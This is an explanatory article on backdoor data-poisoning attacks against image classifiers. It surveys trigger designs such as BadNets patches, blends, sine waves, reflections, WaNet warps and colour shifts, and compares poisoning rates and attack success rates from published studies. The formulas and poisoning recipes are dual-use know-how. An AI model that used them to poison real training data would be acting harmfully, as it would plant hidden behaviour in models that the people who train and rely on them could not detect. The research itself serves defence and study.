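# Patch and distortion triggers in image-classifier backdoors: how much the pattern matters

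## How a backdoor is planted in an image classifier

A backdoor in an image classifier is a learned rule that makes the model give a chosen output when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger is a mark or distortion in the image, such as a small square in one corner or a faint wave across the whole picture. An attacker usually plants the rule by altering a small part of the training data so that the trigger and one label, the target label, repeatedly appear together. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2017 and have since made it work with many kinds of triggers. Because of this variety, some say that the exact pattern (the trigger's shape, colours, position or kind of distortion) matters less than how strongly the model associates it with the target label. Whether they are right depends largely on what "strongly" and "matters" mean.

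### What the attacker changes

An image classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters. It takes in an image as a grid of numbers, returns a probability for each class, and answers with the most probable class. Training starts from images x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …, and a loss function L, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The training procedure adjusts the parameters θ, a little at a time, to make this total as small as it can:

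Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

An image classifier can lower its training loss by using any regularity in the pixels that helps predict the labels, whether it is the outline of a ship or a square that somebody pasted in. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) write the loss on a poisoned training set as two sums, one over the untouched images and one over the attacker's. Ordinary training minimises both at once, so the model learns the normal task from the first sum and the attacker's rule from the second.

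Guo and colleagues distinguish attackers with full control, who train the model themselves (because a customer has outsourced the work, for instance), from those with partial control, who can only slip material into the data that somebody else trains on. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implements sixteen published attacks, of which nine need access only to the data and seven also need control of the training. The data-only attacks reveal more about how much the pattern matters, because the victim trains in the ordinary way and the attacker can use only images and labels. Such an attacker can post a poisoned dataset on a public repository or leave images on the web for someone to collect. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) adds federated learning, in which many parties train one model together and a single malicious participant can contribute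 poisoned examples that escape inspection.

The attacker picks a target label t, a poisoning rate π (the share of training images that carry the trigger) and a trigger function T, which turns a clean image x into a triggered image T(x). In the general form in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), T may apply the same mark every time, one drawn at random from a family of marks, or one that depends on the image.

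In one unusual kind of attack, the attacker changes only the labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced one such attack, called FLIP. They flipped 3% of the labels in a set of 50,000 images and got a model that classified 99.7% of triggered images from one class as the target class. FLIP first trains models on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data and records how they develop. It then selects the label flips that push a model trained on clean images to develop the same way.

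### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label:

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

The condition y ≠ t excludes images that already belong to the target class. Much of the research relies on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). If a researcher included the target class in the count, a harmless model would score about 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to that class.

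Even with the condition in place, a model with no backdoor can have an ASR above zero. Dey and Islam trained models on entirely clean labels and found that they classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer and 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. An ASR of 6% is therefore a sign of a backdoor when trucks are classified as deer, but ordinary confusion when dogs are classified as cats.

Successful attacks usually score far above any such floor. According to Guo and colleagues, the 2017 BadNets attack poisoned a tenth of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and reached an attack success rate (ASR) above 99% while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.17%. Recent results are similar. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports ASRs from 0.967 to 1.000 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The largest loss of clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST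 was 3.3 percentage points, for a linear support vector machine with 20% of the data poisoned, so a trainer who tests only on ordinary images will see little or nothing wrong. A random forest was just as easy to backdoor, which shows that the weakness is not limited to deep networks.

### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker takes images from other classes, adds the trigger and relabels them as the target class. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Twelve of the sixteen attacks in *BackdoorBench* are dirty-label.

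Clean labels are attractive to an attacker because they look correct to anyone who inspects them. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 dirty-label images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then ranked the whole set by the loss of a classifier they had trained on 1,024 trusted images. The 300 highest-loss images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, and their labels were visibly wrong.

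Clean labels make the backdoor much harder to plant. With dirty labels, Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 images, 0.15% of the training set. When they restricted the same attack to images of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class out of ten, even with the trigger on a quarter of that class (1,250 images).

A picture of a truck with an added square and the label "bird" looks almost exactly like the pictures labeled "truck", except for the square. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) explains that the model therefore has to rely heavily on the square to match both labels during training. If the picture shows a bird instead, the model doesn't need the square, because it can already classify the picture from the bird.

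Turner and colleagues tested this explanation by making the clean-label images harder to recognise. They added adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes computed to mislead a separately trained model. The changes were small enough that a person would still accept the label. With 75 such images, the attack passed 50% ASR on half of the classes. The trained models also had a high loss on the poisoned images when the trigger was removed, which is good evidence that they had learned to rely on it. Later designs need fewer poisoned images, and the 2025 survey describes clean-label attacks that succeed at very small poisoning rates. But according to *Checkerboard* (2026), a clean-label trigger must still compete with the real content of the target class, and the model learns it only if it shifts the model's internal features distinctively and consistently.

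In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority used only dirty-label attacks, which are easier for the attacker. Most of these attacks used simple visible patches. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

### A worked example with 500 images

Suppose that an attacker wants CIFAR-10 models to call things birds. The attacker takes 500 training images from the other nine classes, pastes the same small square on each and changes their labels to "bird". The poisoning rate is 1%, and the training set now looks like this:

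| | Label "bird" | Any other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| No square | 5,000 | 44,500 | 49,500 |
| Total | 5,500 | 44,500 | 50,000 |

The bird class has grown to 5,500 images, and 9.1% of them show the square. Guo and colleagues call this percentage the class poisoning ratio. It is easy to confuse with the 1%, and papers on clean-label attacks often quote only the share within one class. Every image with the square is labeled "bird", compared with 10.1% of images without it.

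The usual measure of correlation between two yes-or-no properties is the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. It multiplies the two cells where square and label agree, subtracts the product of the two where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

φ = (500 × 44,500 − 0 × 5,000) / √(500 × 49,500 × 5,500 × 44,500) ≈ 0.29

Every image with the trigger is labeled "bird", but the correlation between the trigger and the label is modest because another 5,000 images have that label and actually show birds.

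Poisoning 1% of the training images is normally enough for the attack to work. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.67% with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, for models that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, though the same 1% rate gave only 56.23% on another dataset, STL10. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues added a small red square to a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Models trained on halves with more red squares gave triggered images the attacker's label more confidently, while their output on clean images stayed about the same. The researchers base what they call feature strength on how steeply that confidence rises with the number of red squares.

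The phi coefficient is a poor guide to whether poisoned images will plant a backdoor. It is about 0.12 for the 75 dirty-label images that sufficed for Turner and colleagues, and about 0.48 for the 1,250 clean-label images that mostly failed. So the claim that the strength of the correlation matters more than the pattern can hold only if "strength" means something other than phi.

**Consistency** is the share of images with the trigger that have the target label. In the example it is 100%. If another 500 images carried the square and kept their true labels, none of them "bird", consistency would fall to 50% and φ to about 0.18.

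**Support** is the number of training images that show the trigger. If it rose from 500 to 5,000 and all of those images were relabelled, consistency would stay at 100% and φ would rise to about 0.67. Support alone does not determine how well an attack works. Khaddaj and colleagues ran two dirty-label attacks at the same 1.5% poisoning rate, and the models still classified 19.9% of triggered images correctly in one and 49.6% in the other.

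**Visibility** is how far the trigger stands out from the natural variation among images. The phi coefficient does not measure it, because a square counts the same whether it is bright red or one shade off its background. Dey and Islam used two triggers: a corner patch that changes 9 pixels by up to 199 brightness steps out of 255, and a wave that changes 951 of the 1,024 pixels by at most 6. A person would notice the patch first, but human perception is not the measure here, because it does not show which trigger a model learns more easily. A less visible trigger may also need more support. When Turner and colleagues made their trigger fainter, 75 poisoned images were no longer enough, but 300 still were.

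These three parts describe the trigger and its label, but not the rest of the image. The failed clean-label attack had perfect consistency, ample support and the same visible mark as the dirty-label attack, but the model could learn the labels without using the trigger. FLIP is stranger because it plants a backdoor with no support at all.

### Two meanings of "the pattern does not matter"

People who say that the pattern does not matter may be answering either of two questions.

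One question is whether the attacker could have chosen a different pattern before training, such as a yellow cross instead of the red square, and had the same success. To find out, a researcher has to train many models that differ only in their trigger pattern and compare their attack success rates. Some experiments assume that patterns are somewhat interchangeable. For example, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) chose the shape, position and colour of many of its triggers at random.

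The other question is whether the trigger shown to a finished model must match the one used in training, such as a red square. To test this, researchers keep the model fixed and vary the trigger. The evidence is mixed. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019), moving a trigger by one row or column of pixels at test time severely weakened the attack. But in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues searched for patterns not used in training and found some that still reached an ASR above 90%, even after defences had made the original trigger useless.

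An attacker can plant a backdoor using almost any pattern as the trigger, but once the classifier has been trained with that pattern, a different one generally won't activate the backdoor. Evidence that many patterns can be used to plant a backdoor therefore doesn't show that they are interchangeable after training.

There are three main views on how much the attacker's choice of trigger before training matters. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) represents the view that networks will pick up almost any consistent pattern, sometimes from one to three examples. Khaddaj and colleagues hold that a trigger is simply another feature of the data and differs from natural features only in its strength. A third view, found in *Checkerboard* and elsewhere, is that some patterns are much easier to learn than others, so an attacker benefits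 from choosing carefully.

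## Patches, blends and distortions used as triggers

The evidence for all three views comes from experiments on a few families of triggers, which differ in how they change an image and in what stays constant across triggered images. A pasted square has the same pixels in every image, a warp applies the same transformation, and some triggers share only the rule that generates them. A model can learn a trigger only from what the triggered images share, which sometimes includes features the attacker did not intend.

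### Small patches: BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tried two triggers on MNIST digits, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They had checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so neither trigger could appear by accident.

Their model was a standard convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each one responds. Without a backdoor, it classified 99.5% of digits correctly. They tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 ways of making the model mistake one digit for another. The ASR was at least 99.91% for every pair, and clean accuracy hardly changed. In a harder version, the trigger had to make the model label each digit as the next one up, so the model had to recognise the digit to give the attacker's answer. This worked on more than 99%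 of triggered images.

Gu and colleagues then used photographs of American traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They compared three patterns, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The attacker wanted the classifier to label stop signs as speed limits.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed limits | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
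| None (no backdoor) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The three patterns look nothing alike, yet their ASRs are within four percentage points of one another. This is weak early evidence that an attacker can choose the pattern freely before training. The attack was tested on only one model per pattern, so the small differences could be due to chance. The patterns were also all conspicuous, similar in size and in the same position, so the comparison leaves out most of the ways triggers can differ. The model with the bomb trigger lost 12 points of accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, about twice as much as the model with the yellow square, a difference the averages don't show. With one model per pattern, it is unclear whether the bomb caused the larger loss.

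The backdoor also worked on a photo from outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

They also looked for the backdoor inside the models. In the digit models, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign models, perhaps because the signs, and therefore the triggers, appear at many sizes and angles. But the last convolutional layer of these models contained three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present.

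To test the role of these neurons, Gu and colleagues strengthened the neurons' input connections and then retrained the model's last layers to classify Swedish signs. Without strengthening, the retrained model correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered ones. With the connections 20 times as strong, it correctly classified 68.3% and 45.1%. The much larger drop in accuracy on triggered signs is good evidence that these neurons helped cause the errors.

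### Blending a pattern into the image

A single formula covers both patches and blends:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here x is the clean image, t is the pattern, m is a mask that gives the pattern's opacity at each pixel, from 0 to 1, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to define the BadNets trigger. For a patch, m is 1 inside a small square and 0 everywhere else. For a blend, m is between 0 and 1, often across the whole picture.

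Take a pixel with a value of 100, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If the pattern has the value 200 at that point and the opacity is 0.2, the result is:

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120

The pixel becomes 20 steps brighter. A black pixel in the same place would become 40 steps brighter, and a pixel already at 200 would not change. In general, the change is m × (t − x), so it varies with the image even though the blend's pattern and opacity stay constant. Triggered images all end up with identical pixels only at full opacity.

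In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested blended triggers on face recognition, using about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They blended a pattern, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, into a small number of extra photographs and labeled them all as the same person. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target label a probability above 85%.

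The model learned the cartoon better than the noise, even though the cartoon had only a tenth of the opacity in the poisoned images. With 115 poisoned images, the ASR was 83.0% for the cartoon at 2% opacity and 53.7% for the noise at 20%. The test images had the pattern at 20% opacity in both cases. An attacker might still prefer the noise, because people find it much harder to notice than the cartoon at the same opacity.

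This ranking did not hold for another model. Chen and colleagues repeated the attack on VGG-Face, a network already trained on a large set of clean faces, and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data. The cartoon was harder to plant in VGG-Face, needing 1,154 images to reach an ASR of 92.7%, whereas 230 had been enough for 95.7% on the first model at the same opacities. The noise was easier to plant and reached 99.9% with just 11 images, compared with 97.4% with 115 images on the first model. How easily a model learns a pattern evidently depends on the features the model already has.

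Chen and colleagues also used glasses as triggers, so that a person could activate the backdoor by wearing them. In the formula, m is above 0 only where the glasses are. At full opacity, 57 poisoned images were enough for an ASR of around 90% with either purple sunglasses or black-framed reading glasses of medium size. When the glasses had 20% opacity in the training images but full opacity in the test, 57 images were still enough for the sunglasses, but the large black frames reached an ASR of only 7.25%.

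The faint black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned images as the faint sunglasses. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because sunglasses cover more of the face. With 577 images, every pair of glasses in this experiment passed 90%.

The choice of glasses therefore mattered a lot when the trigger was faint and few images were poisoned, but much less when the trigger was bolder or more images were poisoned. A comparison that uses only bold triggers, like the traffic-sign comparison, could easily fail to show such a difference.

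### Waves and other added signals

Another way to build a trigger is to add the same signal v to every image:

x′ = x + v

Adding a fixed signal changes a given pixel by the same amount in every image, except where the result would fall outside 0 to 255. In a blend, the amount varies with the image. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, used such fixed signals for clean-label poisoning.

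They chose the signal to suit the images. MNIST digits have a nearly uniform dark background, so they added a ramp, which makes the picture slightly brighter from left to right. A person hardly notices it, but a network can detect it easily. In photographs of traffic signs, the ramp was hard for the network to detect among all the other variation. For these they used a sine wave, which looks like faint vertical stripes:

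v(j) = Δ sin(2πfj / w)

Here j is the pixel's column, w is the image's width, f is the number of waves across the image, and Δ is the height of the wave, which sets the trigger strength. Barni and colleagues used six waves with a height of 20 brightness steps.

The ramp worked much better for some target labels than for others. When a fifth of the target class carried it, the ASR was 77% for the digit 2 and 23% for the digit 4. When two fifths carried it, the figures were 85% and 69%. Clean accuracy stayed above 97%. The pattern was identical each time, so its appearance can't explain the gap. The model may have relied less on the trigger for digits that are easier to recognise without it.

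The sine wave worked less well as a trigger on traffic signs. For four target signs, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 26% to 73%, even though Barni and colleagues averaged only over the seven classes that were easiest to fool. A stronger wave at test time raised the range to 78–93%.

To test how specific the learned cue is, they tied a wave with f = 6 to one traffic sign and a wave with f = 3 to another, in the same model. With stronger waves at test time, the f = 6 wave produced its target label 80% of the time and the f = 3 wave 56%, again averaged over the seven best results. The model had learned, at least in part, to tell the two waves apart.

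An added signal can work as a trigger without having a recognisable shape. In *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) generated a random arrangement of pluses and minuses and made each pixel slightly brighter or darker to match. The arrangement is the same in every triggered image, and together the small changes are easy for a network to detect. The attack success rate (ASR) was almost 100% on three datasets, including CIFAR-10. According to their analysis, the trigger becomes more effective as image resolution increases.

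Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that any trigger can work. The universal approximation theorem states that a neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. They infer that, for any trigger, some set of parameters will produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Even if such parameters exist, the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find them from a few hundred poisoned images, and the failures of the faint black frames and of many clean-label attacks suggest that it often won't.

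Guo and colleagues describe two further triggers that are almost invisible. One hides a pattern in the last binary digit of each pixel value, changing each value by at most 1. With 4% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the trigger's ASR was 96.6%. The last digit stays constant here, and Wang and colleagues point out that a defender can destroy the trigger by replacing those digits with random ones.

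The other is a universal adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern that an attacker computes to push images towards the target label in a similar model, even without poisoning. Poisoning between 1.7% and 4.7% of a set of German traffic signs was enough for an ASR of around 90%. This pattern has an advantage over an arbitrary one because training only has to strengthen a tendency that the model probably has anyway.

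### Reflections

A photograph taken through a window often contains a faint second scene. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, used this as a trigger, which they call Refool:

x′ = x + r ⊗ k

In this formula, r is another photograph, k is a small grid of numbers that determines how its reflection looks, and ⊗ stands for convolution, in which each new pixel is a weighted sum of nearby ones. Liu and colleagues modelled three kinds of reflection. If both scenes are in focus, the reflection is only dimmed. If the reflection is out of focus, it is also blurred. Thick glass produces two dimmed copies of the reflection, slightly offset from each other.

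The signal r ⊗ k varies from image to image because the attacker draws on a set of 200 photographs and picks one of the three kinds of reflection at random. Two triggered images may have no altered pixel values in common, although both have a faint second scene laid over the original.

However, the experiments do not show that the models learned this rule in general. The test images had reflections of the same 200 photographs as the training images, so a model could have succeeded by learning features of those photographs. Liu and colleagues chose the 200 from 5,000 candidates by training a series of models and keeping the reflections that most often produced the target label. They made this selection on German traffic signs and then used the same 200 on four other datasets, including faces. Whatever made these reflections effective was therefore not specific to one type of image.

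Liu and colleagues compared Refool with earlier triggers by poisoning a fifth of the target class in each dataset. The ASRs were as follows:

| Dataset | BadNets patch | Sine wave | Reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 24.1% | 73.3% | 91.7% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 11.4% | 51.9% | 85.7% |
| Chinese traffic signs | 25.2% | 57.4% | 91.7% |
| Faces | 42.9% | 69.0% | 81.3% |
| 12 classes of ImageNet | 15.8% | 63.8% | 82.1% |

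The patch's low scores in the table probably have more to do with the labels than with the pattern. Liu and colleagues used clean labels, whereas the patches that passed 90% for Gu and colleagues had false labels. The comparison still suggests that distortions across the whole image work better with clean labels than a small patch does. It can't show whether this is because of their shape, their size or, in the case of the reflections, the selection process.

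The kind of reflection made little difference. On the German signs, Liu and colleagues obtained ASRs of 87.3%, 90.5% and 90.3% with each kind alone, and 91.7% with all three mixed.

An attacker can also define a trigger without altering any image. Guo and colleagues describe a 2017 attack on a model for handwritten digits that used printed digits as the trigger. The attacker added printed 4s, which made up 1.4% of the training data, and gave them the target label. The model then assigned 99.2% of printed 4s to that label and classified handwritten digits about as well as before.

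### Warps, and the cue that the model actually learned

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, made a trigger by bending the image very slightly. They generated a smooth field of small random displacements, M, and used it to decide where each pixel of the new image takes its value from:

x′(p) = x(p + M(p))

Here p is a position in the image. If M(p) points half a pixel to the right, the new value at p is the average of the pixel at p and the one to its right. In an evenly lit patch of sky, where both pixels have the value 100, nothing changes. At the edge of a wing, where one is 100 and the other 200, the new value is 150. The warp is the same for every image, but the changes in pixel values depend on what the image shows.

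People find WaNet's warps hard to notice. Nguyen and Tran explained several triggers to 40 people and asked them to tell triggered traffic signs from genuine ones. The participants were wrong 28% of the time for WaNet, but at most 7.7% for patches, blends, sine waves or reflections. WaNet was also as effective as the older attacks. The attacker controls the training, and with triggers on about a tenth of the training images, the attack success rate was between 98.8% and 99.9% on four datasets.

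Nguyen and Tran's first models had equally good scores but had apparently learned something other than the warp. The evidence came from Neural Cleanse, a detection method that looks for the smallest pattern that will make a model assign any image a given label. For "airplane", it found a large, roughly airplane-shaped pattern in a clean CIFAR-10 model, but only a few scattered points in the first WaNet model. Nguyen and Tran concluded that the model had learned "pixel-wise artifacts" left by the warping. One plausible source is the averaging of neighbouring pixels, which slightly alters an image's fine texture whichever way it is warped.

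Every warped image in the training data had the target label, so any trace of warping predicted that label perfectly. The model could therefore fit the data without learning the particular warp.

Nguyen and Tran corrected this by adding a second set of warped images, made by adding random displacements to the attacker's warp, and keeping their true labels. About 10% of the training images now had the exact warp and the target label, and about 20% had a disturbed warp and a true label. On CIFAR-10, a tenth of the second group would already belong to the target class, so about 12 of every 30 warped images had the target label. This lowered the consistency of the general traces of warping from 100% to about 40%, while the consistency of the exact warp stayed at 100%.

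After this training, the small scattered pattern disappeared, and Neural Cleanse found a pattern much like the one it finds in a clean model. On CIFAR-10, the new models correctly classified 93.6% of images with a disturbed warp and 94.2% of clean images. The same correction worked on MNIST and the German traffic signs.

The evidence about the first models is somewhat indirect, because Neural Cleanse finds a pattern that is enough to produce the target label, which may not be the cue the model uses on warped images. But the pattern changed once the extra images made the artefacts unreliable, as one would expect if Nguyen and Tran were right.

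The two kinds of model had similar clean accuracy and similar ASRs, so neither number was enough to identify which cue a model had learned. Researchers who compare triggers by ASR alone may therefore conclude that networks learn warps as readily as patches, when the networks have actually learned some simpler by-product of the warping.

Nguyen and Tran also tested whether the choice of warp matters. They trained eight CIFAR-10 models with eight random warps, and the ASR averaged 99.4%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The choice made little difference as long as the warp was strong enough. When they made the displacements very small, the triggered images became almost identical to clean ones and the ASR fell. The model then treated the poisoned images much like ordinary images with wrong labels.

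### Colour shifts and reduced colour depth

In 2023, Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Color Backdoor*, proposed a trigger that has no spatial pattern at all. It shifts the colour of every pixel by the same amount:

(p₁, p₂, p₃) → (p₁ + t₁, p₂ + t₂, p₃ + t₃)

The three numbers describe a pixel's colour, for example its levels of red, green and blue, though the attack also works with other colour representations. The shift (t₁, t₂, t₃) is the same for every pixel and every image. Jiang and colleagues used a tool that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. It highlighted the object in a clean image but the whole picture in a triggered one, as expected if the model was responding to the overall colour.

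Unlike the choice of warp, the choice of colour shift affected the attack success rate (ASR). A large shift looks unnatural and a small one is hard for the model to learn, so Jiang and colleagues searched for the best shift within set limits on how much the image could change. They judged each candidate by briefly training a substitute model and measuring how quickly it learned the poisoned images. The shifts they found had a significantly higher ASR than shifts chosen at random.

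Triggers within one family can therefore differ greatly in how well they work. It is less clear why some shifts work better than others, because the search adjusted both their size and their direction. Part of the advantage may come simply from using as much of the permitted change as possible.

A related distortion reduces the colour depth by rounding each colour value to a coarser scale. If only multiples of 8 are allowed, 98 becomes 96 and 101 becomes 104. Some pixels become darker and others brighter, and only the rounding rule is constant. The Bpp trigger, named after "bits per pixel", works this way.

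Yu and colleagues included Bpp among the 20 types of trigger in their 2026 collection of more than 5,000 backdoored models, so these older designs are still used as tests. They also examined how a few of the models represent triggered images internally. Images with the Bpp trigger formed a group clearly separate from clean images in one type of network but were mixed with them in another. Images with the blended trigger also formed a separate group in one network but not in another. As with the cartoon and the noise in the face recognition models, the effect of a pattern depended partly on the network.

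### Noise that differs from image to image

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues gave every image its own trigger. They used a neural network that hides a short piece of text in a picture by adding faint noise. The text and the network are the same for every image, but the network adapts the noise to the picture, so no two images receive the same noise.

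Li and colleagues used a trigger whose pixels vary from image to image. They poisoned 10% of the training images in two datasets, one with 200 classes of ImageNet photographs and one with the faces of 100 celebrities. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.5% on the photographs and 100% on the faces, about the same as for a white square with a cross in it (99.7% and 100%). Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With 2% of the images poisoned, the ASR was still above 95% on both datasets. A backdoor can therefore be strong without a fixed set of pixels as its trigger.

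Li and colleagues then tested whether the noise made for one image would work on another. On the ImageNet photographs, the ASR fell from 99.5% to 23.3%, but on the faces it fell only from 100% to 98.1%. They suggest that this is because faces are so similar to one another. If so, the face model had learned something that the different versions of the noise had in common, even though their exact pixel values varied from image to image.

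It is unclear what that common element is. The model may have learned to detect the hidden text, or it may have learned to detect any image that the hiding network has altered, just as the first WaNet models seem to have detected warping in general. Either could produce a high ASR. To distinguish them, one could adapt WaNet's use of extra images by hiding other texts in some of the training images, keeping those images' true labels, and checking whether the original text still activates the backdoor.

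## The case that almost any consistent pattern will do

A classifier can learn a backdoor from a pasted square, a slight warp, or noise that changes from one image to the next. The success of these attacks is one reason to think that the pattern hardly matters, as long as it always comes with the same label. The way training works is a better reason to think so.

### Why training rewards an arbitrary cue

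Training rewards any pattern that predicts the labels, so a model may come to rely on one that nobody intended. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a model meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water, so the model can achieve a low loss by using the background instead of the birds themselves. The survey calls this a shortcut and treats data poisoning as a way of deliberately putting one into a dataset.

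An attacker's shortcut can be perfectly consistent, whereas natural shortcuts have exceptions, such as landbirds that stand near water. It can also look nearly the same in every image, whereas birds differ in species, pose and lighting. According to the survey, models tend to favour the simpler correlation, and they lean towards a shortcut when it is less noisy than the intended features.

Yang and colleagues worked out a version of this argument for a much simpler learner, linear regression with two classes labelled −1 and +1. Each image consists of two lists of numbers, one for its real content and one for the pattern. A share q of the +1 images carries the pattern. Their equations imply that, when q is small, adding the pattern to an image raises the model's output by about:

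(q / 2) × (P / V) × N / (N + C)

P is the squared length of the pattern, which is the sum of the squared changes it makes. V is the variance of ordinary images where the pattern goes. C is the squared length of the real content that distinguishes the classes, and N is the variance of that content.

The effect is proportional to q, so there is no minimum number of images below which the pattern has no effect. The pattern's shape and colour enter the formula only through P and V. In this simple setting, two patterns with the same P/V are therefore exactly interchangeable before training, however different they look.

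The last factor measures how much the real content leaves unexplained. If the content identifies the class almost perfectly, C is much larger than N and the factor is close to zero. This is consistent with backdoors being hard to plant with clean labels.

For example, suppose P is 500 times V, N equals C, and one in a thousand of the +1 images carries the pattern. Solving the equations in full shows that the pattern raises the output by about 0.1, on a scale where the two classes are 2 apart. With a pattern a tenth as long, P is a hundred times smaller and the rise is about 0.001. The formula supports the view that any consistent pattern has some effect, but also implies that the effect can be far too small to matter.

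Yang and colleagues do not claim that this analysis carries over to neural networks, so they also tested the idea on real ones.

### What one to three images can do

They used seven patterns. Three were small marks of increasing strength. Three were random noise across the whole image, with pixel values of up to 25%, 50% or 100% of full brightness. They drew each noise pattern once and kept it fixed. The seventh pattern resembled the digit 1, and they added it to pictures of the digit 0 to test whether a pattern would still work if it overlapped the real content of another class.

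For each experiment, Yang and colleagues added the pattern to some training images from one class, as in clean-label poisoning. They marked between 0 and 5,000 images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which have 60,000 training images each, and between 0 and 1,000 in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000.

They measured the result with what they call the spurious score. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives the target class for a test image x, and let x′ be the same image with the pattern. The spurious score is the share of test images for which:

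f(x′) − f(x) > ε

They set ε to one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 on these datasets. An image therefore counts if the pattern raises the target's probability by more than ten percentage points.

With the strongest noise, the score was significantly higher with three marked images than with none in all six cases (three datasets with two target classes each), with each measurement repeated on five networks. The pattern that resembled a 1 also worked. On CIFAR-10, the networks learned the pattern even though training randomly shifted the images, and the pattern with them. Clean accuracy barely changed.

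A spurious score can rise without a high attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a model gives a picture of a 7 a 2% probability of being a 0, and the noise raises this to 15%. The picture counts towards the spurious score, but the model still classifies it as a 7, so the ASR does not change. In principle, this could happen with every test image, giving a spurious score of 100% and an ASR of zero. Yang and colleagues look at probabilities because the effect of a single image can be too subtle to change the model's prediction.

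Their nearest measure to an ASR is accuracy on images from other classes with the pattern added. This accuracy began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked images, well above one to three. The measure also mixes two effects, because strong noise makes images harder to recognise and so lowered the accuracy of models trained without it too.

The random patterns generally had higher scores than the small marks, and Yang and colleagues suggest that networks may learn dispersed patterns more easily than concentrated ones. But the random patterns also changed the images more. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its marked copy was 0.8, 2.6 and 4.3 for the small marks, and 7.7, 14.5 and 23.2 for the random patterns. Because even the weakest random pattern was a larger change than the strongest small mark, the experiment can't show whether the scores rose because the patterns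 were spread out or because the changes were larger.

Size alone accounts for most of the differences in average spurious score among the seven patterns. The correlation between size and score was 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. Seven patterns is a small sample, but the result is roughly what the linear formula predicts, which is that the score depends on the pattern's length and very little on its appearance.

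Results also differed between networks. Simple networks without convolutions learned the strongest small mark from fewer than 100 images, and a small convolutional network needed slightly more. The larger networks that Yang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 (ResNets and VGG16) essentially failed to learn it. It is hard to say whether the network was responsible, because the dataset and the random shifting changed too. But perfect consistency did not ensure that a network learned a small mark, even on a measure much more lenient than ASR.

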